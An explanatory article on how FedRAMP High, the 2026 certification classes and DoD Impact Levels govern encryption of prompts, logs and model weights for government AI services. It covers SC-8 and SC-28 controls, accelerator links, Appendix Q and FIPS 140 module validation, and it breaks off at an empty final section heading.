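# FedRAMP High and DoD Impact Level encryption requirements for government deployments of frontier AI models

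## What are FedRAMP High and the DoD impact levels?

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government programme that assesses the security of the cloud services federal agencies use. Its strictest set of requirements has long been called FedRAMP High and covers unclassified data whose loss would do severe harm. The Defense Department builds on FedRAMP's assessments with its own requirements and sorts the data it puts in clouds into four Impact Levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. A company that wants to sell a frontier AI model to the government as a cloud service must meet the requirements of one or both schemes, and the encryption it must use depends partly on the level its product falls under.

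### From harm to a list of controls

Both schemes start from an assessment of the harm a security failure could cause. Under FIPS 199, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency rates each of its information systems by the harm that would result if the system lost confidentiality (someone reads data they should not), integrity (someone alters or destroys data) or availability (people who need the system or its data cannot access it). The rating is low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

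Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the agency uses the highest of these three ratings as the system's overall level, as FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains. An ambulance dispatch system might hold nothing very secret and still be a High system, because people could die if it went down.

The level then determines the baseline, the set of security controls a system starts with. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of controls, which are requirements such as keeping audit logs or encrypting stored files. Its companion, 800-53B, lists the controls for low, moderate and high systems, and agencies tailor that list to each system. FedRAMP built its Low, Moderate and High baselines for cloud services from the same catalogue, which is why the names match.

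Defense systems follow a variant, Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems, which governs national security systems (those used for intelligence, military or classified work). It keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In Defense Department documents, "HHx" means high confidentiality, high integrity and an availability rating left open. The military customer has to check whether a service's availability is good enough and write any further availability requirements into the contract.

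### The service, its boundary and the two approvals

The government assesses a cloud service offering, meaning one specific product, rather than the company that sells it. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA's) rulebook for companies whose clouds host military data, makes this distinction because one company may sell several offerings and hold approval for only some of them. A claim that an AI lab "is FedRAMP High" is therefore incomplete unless it names the product.

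One cloud offering can also be built on another. In an example from the guide, company A runs its software on company B's infrastructure, inside company C's data centre, and the requirements apply to all three. Company A inherits B's compliance for the parts that B runs, but A's software still needs its own assessment. A lab that serves a model from another provider's government cloud is in company A's position.

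The authorization boundary encloses the systems, people and data flows that an assessment covers. FedRAMP is replacing the practice of drawing this boundary in one large diagram with a "Minimum Assessment Scope", and expects existing services to make the change at or before their first annual assessment after 1 January 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). Some systems will still fall outside the scope, and a lab's training systems may well be among them.

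Approval for a civilian agency takes two steps. FedRAMP first certifies that a service has completed its assessment and makes the evidence available. An agency official then reads that evidence, considers how the agency will configure and use the service, and signs an authority to operate (ATO), a written acceptance of the risk of running a particular system. Certification does not replace the ATO. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people in and out of government had read "FedRAMP authorization" as accepting the risk on behalf of every agency, so the programme now uses "FedRAMP Certification" instead.

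The Defense Department authorizes cloud services in two steps. First, an accredited outside assessor tests the service, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization, which allows the offering to host Defense Department data at a given Impact Level. From Level 4 upwards, some part of the department must sponsor the application for provisional authorization. Second, the mission owner, the military customer that puts its data or application in the cloud, must get an ATO from its own authorizing official. AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*, a page for Amazon's military customers, explains that Amazon's provisional authorizations cover its infrastructure and that customers inherit its physical security without having to describe it again, but must document the controls on whatever they build there and get an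 ATO for it.

With some exceptions, *239.7602-1 General*, a clause in DoD's acquisition rules, lets contracting officers award cloud contracts only to providers that hold a provisional authorization at the appropriate level.

FedRAMP considers a commercial cloud service to be usually just something a federal system uses. In its view, the laws for federal information systems apply to the service itself only if the government built it or the provider runs it on the government's behalf under an explicit contract. DISA's guide instead treats a company that operates its own cloud offering as essentially a contractor running an information system for an agency, which brings the vendor further under the government's rules. Under either reading, the assessed service does not automatically include every computer the vendor owns.

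### Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6

An Impact Level combines the sensitivity of the data with the damage its loss could do. The table and the quotations from DISA's guide follow its January 2025 release. "CUI" is controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires the government to safeguard.

| Impact Level | Data it admits | FedRAMP baseline underneath |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data, and non-public unclassified data that is not CUI | Moderate |
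| 4 | CUI and other non-public mission data | Moderate, plus Defense Department additions |
| 5 | CUI that needs more protection than Level 4 gives, and unclassified data from national security systems | High, plus Defense Department additions |
| 6 | Classified data up to Secret | High, plus Defense Department additions and a set of controls for classified systems |

Data above Secret falls outside the guide altogether, and the intelligence community has its own approved clouds for it.

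The guide describes the harm from disclosure at Levels 4, 5 and 6 in the same terms, as a "serious adverse effect". Level 6 differs because the data is classified. The choice between Levels 4 and 5 is partly a matter of judgement. Data from a national security system must go to Level 5 or higher, but for ordinary CUI, the information owner or the responsible official decides whether Level 4 protects it well enough, unless a law or regulation specifies the level. Two offices with similar documents could therefore reasonably choose different levels and have different AI products available to them.

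Vendors mention FedRAMP High and Level 5 together because Level 5 requires the High baseline, but Level 5 also requires an assessment of the department's own controls. For Level 4, the department accepts a High assessment after checking general readiness and the vendor's policy on security clearances, with further controls where the data requires them. A service that has passed FedRAMP at Moderate or High may host Level 2 data without separate written authorization from DISA.

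A cloud provider can hold different impact levels in different regions. AWS lists its ordinary US East and West regions at Level 2, its GovCloud regions at Levels 2, 4 and 5, and a separate Secret Region at Level 6. A model that runs in one of these regions is not automatically available in the others.

The term "impact level" is easy to confuse because civilian agencies also use it, to mean low, moderate or high. The guide warns that the numbered levels "are a DOD construct only" and that it is inaccurate to attach a Defense Department number to FedRAMP. There is no "FedRAMP IL5", although the phrase appears in marketing.

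DISA has revised the guide several times since. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the 30 June 2026 release, found that the most important changes were new rules about the vendor's staff and facilities. It also notes that the new text uses the name "Department of War".

### Classes A to D, and the two routes to them

In 2026 FedRAMP replaced Low, Moderate and High as the names of its certifications with Classes A to D. It chose letters and avoided the word "level" to prevent confusion with the DoD's numbered impact levels. Under the existing assessment route, Class D covers the High baseline, Class C covers Moderate, and Class B covers Low and a lighter version for simple software, according to FedRAMP's notice of 25 February 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026), a FedScoop report, also matches Class C with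 Moderate and Class D with High. Class A is a new entry grade for pilots.

"FedRAMP High" and "Class D" refer to the same assessment baseline, with changes that FedRAMP described as minor. MAD Security's *FedRAMP's Biggest Terminology Change in Years*, a vendor's guide for defence contractors, says that FedRAMP will print the old names in brackets after the new ones until the end of 2026.

FedRAMP nevertheless tells agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for low, moderate and high. The impact level describes how much harm an agency would suffer if its system were compromised, while the class describes how much evidence a vendor has promised to supply about its product, and how often. On this view, a Class B service may be as secure as a Class D one, but its vendor chose not to pay for the extra documentation. FedRAMP says an agency may use a Class C service in a High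 system if it adds compensating controls, and that Class D is adequate for most unclassified systems at any impact level.

This is a fair account of what a certificate can prove, but it gives the buyer more work. Under the old names, an official could match a High system with a High service and assume that was enough. Now the official has to read the package and check many things, including what the vendor encrypts and how.

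A vendor can reach a class by two routes. The older one, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. The vendor documents how it meets each control in the baseline, and an independent assessor checks the work. Traditionally, an agency sponsors the vendor. The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written description with Key Security Indicators, which are measures of security outcomes that software can check repeatedly. Under 20x, the vendor applies directly to FedRAMP.

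Class D certification is not yet available through the 20x route. FedRAMP (2026) opened the route for Class A on 3 August and set 31 August as the opening date for Classes B and C. Will reported in early November that the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first full Class C certification under the new rules, and that no service had yet earned Class D through 20x. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposes a pilot of at most ten services, with final submissions due in March 2027. The pilot is aimed at work where a failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life. Candidates would first need a full 20x Class C certification, and their products would have to run on Class D infrastructure. FedRAMP expects 20x Class D to provide more assurance than the current Class D, but doubts that many commercial vendors will pay for it.

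Services now at FedRAMP High got there through Rev5. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028. So far 20x has covered only services hosted on clouds that already hold a Rev5 certification, which is a problem for companies that run their own data centres. Rules for other services are due in 2027.

### What there is to encrypt

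Encryption in transit protects data moving across a network, such as from an analyst's browser to a server. Encryption at rest protects data stored on disks and in backups. SP 800-53 covers the first in control SC-8(1) and the second in SC-28(1). FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) links both controls to its rules on cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that performs the encryption. It also requires vendors to record which modules have a FIPS 140 validation, the government's certification after laboratory testing.

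Encryption in use protects data while a processor is working on it. This is harder than encrypting disks or connections because ordinary computation needs readable data. Even when both are encrypted, a server holds plain text in its memory while it answers a question, and an intruder who controls the machine may be able to copy it. "Confidential computing" hardware keeps memory encrypted and decrypts its contents only inside a protected part of the processor, which is meant to keep out even the cloud operator's administrators.

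When an analyst asks an AI service to summarise a draft contract, the text crosses the network encrypted. A server decrypts it and places it in the memory of an accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. That memory already holds the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The chip computes an answer, the service sends it back, and a copy of the exchange may go into a log on disk.

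The prompts and outputs, the model weights, and the training cluster need separate treatment. The prompts and outputs are the agency's information, and the agency's rating of them determines which levels and baselines apply. The model weights usually belong to the lab, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Like the prompts and outputs, they are stored on disk, cross a network when a server loads them, and sit in memory while the model answers. The training cluster is the set of linked accelerators, network and storage on which the lab made the weights. It may be in another data centre under another operator, and training may have finished months before the analyst typed anything. The cluster can also hold other copies of the same weights, as well as models that the lab has never offered to the government.

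A vendor can encrypt any of these and leave the others exposed, so "the data is encrypted" means little unless the reader knows whose data is covered and on which machines. The rating scheme also measures harm to the agency, so it may not reflect the harm from stolen model weights, which a thief could copy without touching the agency's files or interrupting its service.

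## What must be encrypted under FedRAMP High?

A provider at FedRAMP High must encrypt the government data it stores and protect the data it transmits, including data sent between machines inside its own data centre. FedRAMP has let providers protect transmitted data by physically protecting the cables instead of encrypting the data. No control in the baseline requires a provider to encrypt data while a processor is working on it.

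*FedRAMP Controls*, an overview by the consultancy Elevate Consult, counts 410 controls in the High baseline that FedRAMP published in 2023. The main encryption rules are in six of them, all from the NIST catalogue's System and Communications Protection (SC) family. SC-8 and SC-8(1) cover data in transit, SC-28 and SC-28(1) cover data at rest, SC-12 covers keys, and SC-13 covers the type of cryptography. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds a more specific requirement to the control.

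All six also apply at Moderate and Low, so these controls do not require a provider that moves up to High to encrypt more of its data. High adds a requirement about lost keys and some requirements to inspect encrypted traffic.

### The blanks in the controls

NIST leaves blanks in many of its controls, which it calls parameters, for each organisation to fill. Until 2026 FedRAMP filled most of them itself. The template that FedRAMP gave to High providers had these values:

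| Control | NIST's text, with the blank | FedRAMP's value at High |
|---|---|---|
| SC-8 | Protect the ___ of transmitted information | Confidentiality and integrity |
| SC-8(1) | Use cryptography to ___ during transmission | Prevent unauthorized disclosure and detect changes |
| SC-12 | Manage cryptographic keys according to ___ | Federal requirements |
| SC-13 | Use ___ for each cryptographic purpose | FIPS-validated or NSA-approved cryptography |
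| SC-28 | Protect the ___ of stored information | Confidentiality and integrity |

FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, the current text, keeps all of these controls for Class D but leaves the blanks for the provider to fill in. Under SC-8, which applies broadly to data in transit, a provider may now choose to protect confidentiality, integrity or both. SC-28(1) requires cryptography that prevents both disclosure and modification of stored information, but the provider decides which information and which components or media it covers.

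FedRAMP announced the change in June. *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) argues that providers tend to commit only to the required minimum. If FedRAMP requires something every 30 days, they promise it every 30 days, even when their commercial product does it daily. FedRAMP also thought the old values pushed companies to build government-only versions of their products. Many of those values came from standards that the defence and homeland security departments had agreed before they adopted commercial clouds.

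The ceiling argument is convincing for time limits but much weaker for encryption in transit. The old value there, "confidentiality and integrity", was already the highest option on the list, so a provider can only match it or choose less. The provider must record its choice where FedRAMP and the agencies can review it, so an agency that reads the record will see if the choice is weaker than the old value.

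Both versions of the rules matter for now. New Rev5 applicants must use the new rules from 1 January 2027, and existing services must switch at their first independent assessment completed after that date. Most High packages that agencies open in December 2026 will still follow the older text.

### Keys and types of cryptography

SC-12 requires a provider to establish and manage its cryptographic keys according to requirements it now defines itself. Previously, it had to follow federal requirements. FedRAMP had also added a rule that allowed wildcard certificates, which cover every address under one domain name, between a provider's own machines but not where customers connect.

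SC-12(1), which applies only at High, requires a provider to keep information available when users lose their keys. In practice, the provider needs a spare key or another way to access the data, and must protect it as carefully as the original key.

These rules don't specify who holds the keys. The NIST catalogue contains an enhancement, SC-12(6), under which an organisation keeps physical control of its keys when an outside provider encrypts its stored information. But FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, which lists the whole family of controls, does not assign this enhancement to any class. A provider at FedRAMP High may therefore hold the keys to its customers' data, which would let it decrypt that data. Customer-held keys come up again at Impact Level 5.

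SC-13 covers hashing, random number generation and key generation as well as encryption. Its current version refers providers to FedRAMP's separate rules on cryptographic modules, which determine which products qualify. FedRAMP now expects FIPS 140 validated encryption only for sensitive data and, according to its summary of the 2026 changes, no longer assumes that all federal customer data and metadata is sensitive. Providers document where they use this encryption, and each agency judges whether that use suits its purpose.

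### Which internal flows count

For some years, FedRAMP tolerated services that encrypted the connection from the customer's browser but sent much of their internal traffic in plain text. According to InfusionPoints' *FedRAMP in Five* (2020), the accepted reading had been that a provider must encrypt traffic crossing the system boundary and some key streams inside it. By early 2020, FedRAMP's programme office was enforcing a stricter reading that required providers to encrypt all traffic inside the boundary too, wherever the protocol supported encryption.

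FedRAMP later wrote an even broader rule into its guidance on SC-8. The older High template applies the control to "all data in transit" and gives these examples:

- data crossing the system boundary
- data passing between compute instances, including containers (isolated software packages that share a machine)
- data going from a compute instance to storage
- copies passing between availability zones, which are separate sites in one cloud region
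- backups on their way to storage
- data going from a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, to a compute instance
- traffic from management tools, such as log collectors and scanners.

A service assessed against the older text must therefore protect every flow, even on a private network. For a provider that runs containers under Kubernetes, a common system for managing them, this includes traffic between containers, the messages that control the cluster, and the downloads of container images, according to myctrl.tools' *SC-8 Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity*, an independent reference page. The page recommends a "service mesh", software that encrypts connections between containers and makes each end prove its identity.

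It is less clear whether the list still binds a service assessed under the 2026 rules, because FedRAMP deleted it along with most of its other guidance on the controls. FedRAMP gave little warning. In April, it had proposed changes to this family of controls only for SC-7 (boundary protection) and SC-13, not for SC-8 or SC-28, so people commenting on that proposal had no reason to argue for keeping the list.

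The control still covers "transmitted information" without limiting it to traffic that crosses the boundary. NIST's discussion, reprinted by myctrl.tools, applies SC-8 to internal and external networks and to any system component that can transmit information. An assessor therefore still has good grounds to insist that internal flows be encrypted, but can no longer cite a FedRAMP list that names each one.

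### When a guarded cable can replace encryption

Under the older text, a provider could protect data in transit with cryptography, physical means, or both. FedRAMP "strongly encouraged" cryptography under SC-8(1) but accepted physical protection under SC-8(5) on certain conditions.

The data had to stay inside a Controlled Access Area, a space with strictly limited entry. A provider could qualify a space by implementing seven enhancements from NIST's physical security controls, which cover measures such as guards, escorts and video surveillance, and adding them to its security plan.

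Where a cable left such an area, the provider had to run it through a hardened or alarmed "protected distribution system". NIST describes this as a wire or fibre-optic line with enough physical, electrical, acoustic and electromagnetic safeguards to carry classified information unencrypted. FedRAMP took the construction rules from CNSSI 7003, an instruction for national security systems, and the line had to begin and end in a Controlled Access Area. Few providers would go to this trouble between two sites when they could encrypt the link, so the physical alternative is mostly useful inside a single building.

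The 2026 rules make the status of SC-8(5) doubtful. It remains in the catalogue, but FedRAMP assigns it to no class and has removed the guidance that let it stand in for SC-8(1). SC-8(1) is in the Class D baseline and makes no exception for cables in guarded rooms. Read literally, the new text is stricter than the old, because every transmission now needs some form of cryptography.

FedRAMP probably did not intend that. It presented the changes as giving providers more flexibility, and NIST's method for tailoring a baseline allows compensating controls, which are alternative safeguards that provide similar protection. A provider could propose physical protection as one. Until FedRAMP clarifies the point, a provider that relies on guarded cables should expect to have to justify them, and an agency should ask whether its provider relies on them.

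### Links between accelerators

A large AI model often does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so the operator splits it across several. While the model answers, these chips constantly exchange intermediate results, which are numbers computed partly from the user's prompt. These numbers are harder to read than the prompt, but they come from the agency's information, so treating them as harmless would be rash.

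FedRAMP's older text also covers links between chips in different servers. It names traffic between compute instances, and two servers running parts of one model are compute instances. The operator must encrypt the link or meet the conditions for physical protection. To meet those conditions, the provider must have chosen SC-8(5), added the seven physical enhancements and documented this in its plan; using an authorised data centre is not enough. If the provider has done this, the service can comply with FedRAMP High even if prompts and intermediate results travel between the servers unencrypted.

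Links between chips inside one server are harder to classify. FedRAMP's examples all involve separate machines, sites or services. Read literally, "all data in transit" would cover a link inside a chassis, and so would NIST's reference to any component that can transmit information. But an assessor could also reasonably treat the whole server as one component. The choice makes little practical difference under the older text, because a server in a Controlled Access Area already has the physical protection that SC-8(5) requires. It would matter more if FedRAMP applied the new wording of SC-8(1) literally, because the operator would then need hardware that can encrypt those links.

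A link between buildings is a simpler case. Once the cable leaves the controlled area, the operator needs encryption or the hardened line.

An agency buying a model from a lab may have to check both the lab's FedRAMP package and its cloud provider's to learn whether and how these links are encrypted. If the lab rents its accelerators from a FedRAMP-certified cloud provider, it can inherit some of that provider's controls. *System Security Plan (SSP)*, FedRAMP's older guidance on documenting a service, instructs the lab to name the controls it inherits but not to describe how the provider implements them, since that detail is in the provider's own package.

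A lab that inherits encryption controls from its infrastructure provider still has some work to do. Some infrastructure services encrypt by default, but many require the customer to turn encryption on, and FedRAMP made the company building on them responsible for checking that it was configured properly.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose the analyst from the earlier example asks an AI service to summarise a draft contract, and the service runs at FedRAMP High under the older text. The service logs each exchange, and its load balancer, as is common, decrypts incoming requests before passing them on. TLS in the table stands for Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections.

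| Step | What happens | Controls | Is the text readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop to load balancer | The prompt crosses the authorization boundary inside a TLS connection | SC-8(1), with SC-12 for the keys and SC-13 for the cryptography | Not on the network |
| In the load balancer | The load balancer decrypts the request and picks a server | None of the six while the text is in memory | Yes, briefly |
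| Load balancer to inference server | The prompt travels inside the data centre | SC-8(1) or SC-8(5) | Only if the provider relies on a guarded cable |
| In the server and accelerator memory | The server decrypts the prompt and the accelerator computes an answer | SC-4 and SC-39 for isolation, but no encryption control | Yes, for as long as the work lasts |
| Between servers, if the model spans several | Accelerators exchange intermediate results | SC-8(1) or SC-8(5) | Intermediate results are exposed if the provider relies on a guarded cable |
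| Log store | The server sends a copy of the exchange to a log, which goes on disk | SC-8(1) or SC-8(5) on the way, SC-28(1) on the disk | Not on the disk |
| Backup | The provider copies the log to a second site | SC-8(1) or SC-8(5) on the way, SC-28(1) at the destination | Not on the disk |

The answer returns to the analyst along the same route, under the same controls.

The contract is in plain text in the load balancer and again in the inference server and its accelerators. The second exposure matters more because the model runs there and the whole exchange is present at once. SC-4 requires the provider to prevent information from leaking through shared resources, so one customer's prompt should not be readable in accelerator memory later assigned to another customer. SC-39 requires a separate execution domain for each running process. Both controls restrict what other software can reach,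 but neither makes the memory unreadable to someone who controls the machine. The baseline leaves confidential computing optional for the provider. Whether these controls protect the model's weights depends on whether weights count as protected data, which a later section discusses.

Full-disk encryption protects the log store if someone steals the disk. But the running system decrypts the data for any process that has permission to read it, so an intruder using a stolen administrator's account may be able to read every log. Encrypting individual files or records can limit this if the provider denies key access to the accounts that can read the disk.

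Two controls that apply only at High can create more places where data is readable. SI-4(10) requires the provider to make selected encrypted traffic visible to its monitoring tools. AC-4(4) requires it to prevent encrypted information from bypassing the checks on where data may flow, whether by decrypting the traffic, blocking it or ending the session. Both controls help catch intruders who hide stolen files inside encrypted connections, but a provider that meets them by decrypting traffic adds another system where the data is readable and must secure that system too.

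A different control, MP-5, applies if the backup leaves the secure area on a tape or drive. Its older text required the provider to encrypt digital media before it left the controlled environment.

### Appendix Q, the record of what is encrypted

Under the older rules, a provider explained how it met the controls' encryption requirements in Appendix Q of its system security plan, the document that described its service and controls. FedRAMP's (2023) template for the appendix has three tables.

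Each row in the table for data in transit covers one flow. The provider names the component at each end, the cryptographic module that component uses, and the module's vendor and validation certificate number, then selects the TLS version. One of FedRAMP's sample rows covers traffic from a load balancer to a set of application servers, the third step in the analyst's example. The table for data at rest has a row for each store, such as a database or a storage bucket, and the provider states whether it encrypts the full disk, single files, single records or nothing. The third table lists other uses of cryptography, such as digital signatures and login tokens.

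If a module lacked validation, the provider had to write "No FIPS". If a flow or store had no encryption, the provider had to write "Unencrypted" and add a note on how it planned to fix the problem. A completed Appendix Q could therefore contain admitted gaps, and an agency that saw only the certification would not know about them. The template also has no table for data in use, so it has no row for accelerator memory, where the analyst's contract is most exposed.

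FedRAMP is retiring the security plan and its appendices. A Certification Package Overview will describe the service and its boundary, and a Security Decision Record will explain how the provider meets each control. FedRAMP is keeping part of Appendix Q. Providers must still record the cryptographic modules used in each service, or group of services, where cryptography protects federal customer data. This requirement applies to new Rev5 applicants from 1 January 2027, and the grace period for existing services ends on 1 June 2027.

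The new record may show fewer unencrypted flows than the old one, because the provider lists modules where it uses cryptography, and a flow without any has no module to list. The old template required a row marked "Unencrypted" for such a flow. The gap ought to appear in the provider's account of SC-8 in the Security Decision Record, if the provider gives enough detail. FedRAMP has also replaced the old plans for fixing weaknesses with a list of accepted weaknesses, on the grounds that providers mostly used the plans to tolerate weaknesses for a long time. The list may well be a more accurate description of what providers do, but the change removes the expectation of a date by which the provider would encrypt the flow.

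### Microsoft's GCC High

FedRAMP authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data, even though the government's reviewers could not establish how Microsoft protected data moving between its servers. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, drew on an internal government report from late 2024. The reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and had little confidence in their ability to assess the system's overall security. The headline quotes one team member's verdict on the package.

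According to the reviewers, Microsoft had tried for years to explain how it protects information moving between servers, but had never fully done so. SC-8 covers this kind of internal traffic, and a provider would list it row by row in the first table of Appendix Q.

Dudley and Burke found breakdowns at every stage of the review. They also point to a possible conflict of interest, because cloud companies hire and pay the outside firms that assess them. Tony Sager, a computer scientist and National Security Agency veteran, told ProPublica that the result was "security theater".

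The reviewers could not tell from the package whether Microsoft had encrypted the traffic, and an agency relying on the same documents could not have told either. This does not prove that Microsoft left the traffic unencrypted, since a company can encrypt every link in a very large product and still be unable to give a clear account of it.

The episode partly supports FedRAMP's complaint that detailed government templates do not by themselves produce good evidence, but it is a poor reason to ask for less detail about internal flows. A reviewer using the older text could point to a named flow and ask which module protected it, while a reviewer under the 2026 rules would first have to establish that the flow exists.

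## Which encryption products count as compliant?

At FedRAMP High, encryption generally counts as compliant only if it runs on a cryptographic module that holds a FIPS 140 certificate, or on a patched version of such a module. A vendor's statement that it uses AES-256 or TLS is not enough. AES-256 is a published method of encrypting data with a 256-bit key, and TLS is a published protocol. The code or circuitry that implements them can still have flaws, such as generating keys that an attacker can guess, so FIPS 140 validation examines that code or circuitry.

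NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats data encrypted by a module without a validation certificate as unprotected plaintext, however good the algorithm. When an agency requires its information to be encrypted, the module must therefore be validated.

"Compliant" is a weaker claim than "validated". According to NIST, a vendor that calls its product FIPS 140-3 compliant believes the product meets the standard, while a validated product has passed independent testing and has a certificate number. FedRAMP does not let providers describe their products to it as "FIPS compliant". A buyer should ask for the certificate number and look it up.

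### What a validation tests

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test its module, and the laboratory sends a report to the CMVP, whose reviewers check it and issue the certificate. Before the program began in 1995, each government office had to judge encryption products for itself, with no common requirements.

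Testing covers both the algorithms and the module as a whole. For the algorithms, the tester runs the module on set inputs and compares its outputs with known answers, which shows, for example, that the module implements AES correctly. For the module as a whole, the laboratory checks a list of requirements in 11 areas, such as whether the module can erase its keys and whether it tests itself when it starts. For each requirement, the vendor must supply specified evidence and the laboratory must carry out a specified test.

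Certificates come in four security levels, each of which adds to the one below. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*, a security vendor's guide, describes them as follows:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and basic requirements, with no specific physical protection |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and access according to a user's role |
| 3 | Detection of tampering and a response to it, and access according to a user's identity |
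| 4 | Physical protection meant to withstand advanced attacks |

FedRAMP's rules on modules do not specify a level, so a Level 1 software library can satisfy them. One example is the Go Cryptographic Module, which provides encryption for programs written in Go. Its entry in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, updated 2026) lists an overall Level 1, physical security as not applicable, and an expiry date of 12 November 2031. The certificate applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it does not cover the strength of keys loaded from outside the module.

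A product that contains a validated module is not itself validated, and NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. FIPS 140 does not address, for example, an AI service that runs every connection through a validated library but leaves the keys where any administrator can read them.

### How a patch takes a module outside its certificate

Each certificate names the module version the laboratory tested and the environment in which it ran. If the vendor changes the code, even to fix a security flaw, the certificate still covers only the old version. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated 2026) explains that the CMVP can vouch only for the configuration the laboratory tested.

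NIST nevertheless strongly recommends patching. It advises fixing the known flaw quickly and then having a laboratory test the new version. The CMVP offers an expedited review when the patch fixes a published vulnerability. NIST leaves the decision to each organisation because the CMVP lacks the information and authority to make it.

Cloud providers used to face conflicting federal requirements. They had to patch known flaws and also run validated modules, but might be unable to do both for some weeks or months after a flaw became public. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) proposed a way to resolve this conflict. It cited Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library that let attackers read a server's memory. It also cited figures from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA showing that, of the flaws attackers are known to exploit,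 they were using 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

### The January 2025 policy on update streams

FedRAMP's board approved the resulting policy on 16 January 2025. The policy distinguishes two ways of taking software updates (FedRAMP, 2025). A provider on a "validated module stream" installs only versions that have a certificate, while one on an "update stream" installs the latest patches whether or not the changed module has a certificate. When the duty to use validated modules conflicts with the duty to patch, FedRAMP generally prefers the patch.

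The preference has limits. A provider may have reason to keep a validated module with a known flaw if it has already blocked the flaw by other means, and the policy expects it to weigh that case. It also attaches conditions:

- The provider must carry out a risk evaluation and record in its security plan which kind of stream it uses by default.
- It must report the modules it uses, with their versions, in the monitoring data it sends to FedRAMP and the agencies.
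- If it uses update streams, it must keep evidence that updated major versions went to the CMVP within six months of release.
- If it uses an unvalidated module that does not descend from a validated one, it must file a plan for replacing it, and the independent assessor must examine the module comprehensively.

The six-month deadline applies only to major versions, so a series of small patches may never trigger it. The provider meets the deadline by submitting the new version for CMVP review, and can keep using that version for as long as the review takes.

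The deadline is also hard to meet because a module reaches the CMVP only when the laboratory has finished its report, and the laboratory stage alone can last much longer than six months. Microsoft's main cryptographic library for Windows Server 2025 entered NIST's *IUT List*, which shows modules under test in laboratories, on 10 April 2025 and was still there on 28 November 2026. The provider often has little control over this, since it did not write the module and cannot submit it. The policy says only that providers "should" ask their suppliers to resubmit modified modules.

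Some uses of cryptography do not need a validated module. If one layer of encryption already protects the data with a validated module, a second layer around it can use an unvalidated one. A provider that encrypts prompts with a validated module inside its service could therefore run a service mesh with unvalidated encryption on top. FedRAMP also makes allowance for outside parties whose software the provider cannot control, such as members of the public using their own phones.

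If a lab inherits modules from another company's certified cloud, it lists each module's name, version and use in Appendix Q, but gives the cloud service's FedRAMP identifier instead of a certificate number. An agency that wants the certificate number has to look in the cloud provider's package.

### The 2026 rules, class by class

FedRAMP replaced much of this with a few sentences when it launched its Cryptographic Module Use rules on 24 June 2026. The obligation to use validated modules, or update streams of them, to protect federal customer data now depends on the certification class. FedRAMP sets it out as follows:

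| Class | Use of validated modules or their update streams |
|---|---|
| A and B | MAY |
| C | SHOULD |
| D, which covers the High baseline | MUST |

Providers must keep a record of modules that shows which are validated or descend from validated ones. They SHOULD also configure agency accounts to use such modules by default where available. Because this is a recommendation, not a requirement, even at Class D an agency ought to check whether it has to turn on a FIPS mode itself.

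The looser wording below Class D follows from FedRAMP's view that not all federal data is sensitive. An earlier version of the text, FedRAMP's *Using Cryptographic Modules*, applies this reasoning to the Moderate level and adds that a provider must still document and justify a decision not to use validated modules. The argument is consistent with NIST's manual, since FIPS 140 exists to protect sensitive information, but it leaves the agency to notice when its own data is sensitive. Perplexity's service is Class C, where FedRAMP says providers SHOULD use validated modules but does not require them to. If an official puts controlled unclassified information into a Class C service whose modules lack certificates, NIST would treat that information as stored in plain text.

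The new rules are stricter than the January 2025 policy at Class D, where they contain no allowance for an unvalidated module with a plan to replace it. They are looser in that they do not repeat the six-month deadline for resubmission. A provider could read them as permission to run an update stream for as long as the original certificate stays active, normally five years for a new certificate.

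On 5 October FedRAMP closed a possible loophole by excluding from the update stream any algorithm that the certified version did not have, because no one has validated that algorithm in the module. A second amendment, on 13 October, added more related NIST controls to the list, including those for data in transit and at rest.

The dates on which the rules take effect depend on the route to certification:

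| | 20x | Rev5 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers may adopt early from | 4 July 2026 | 4 July 2026 |
| New certifications must comply from | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Existing certifications must comply from | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Grace period ends | At the first independent assessment started after 1 January 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

As of December 2026, FedRAMP High services hold Rev5 certifications because 20x does not yet offer Class D. The January 2025 policy therefore still applies to them, unless their providers have adopted the new rules early. The new rules' mandatory requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and providers have until 1 June 2027 to meet it.

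### The end of FIPS 140-2

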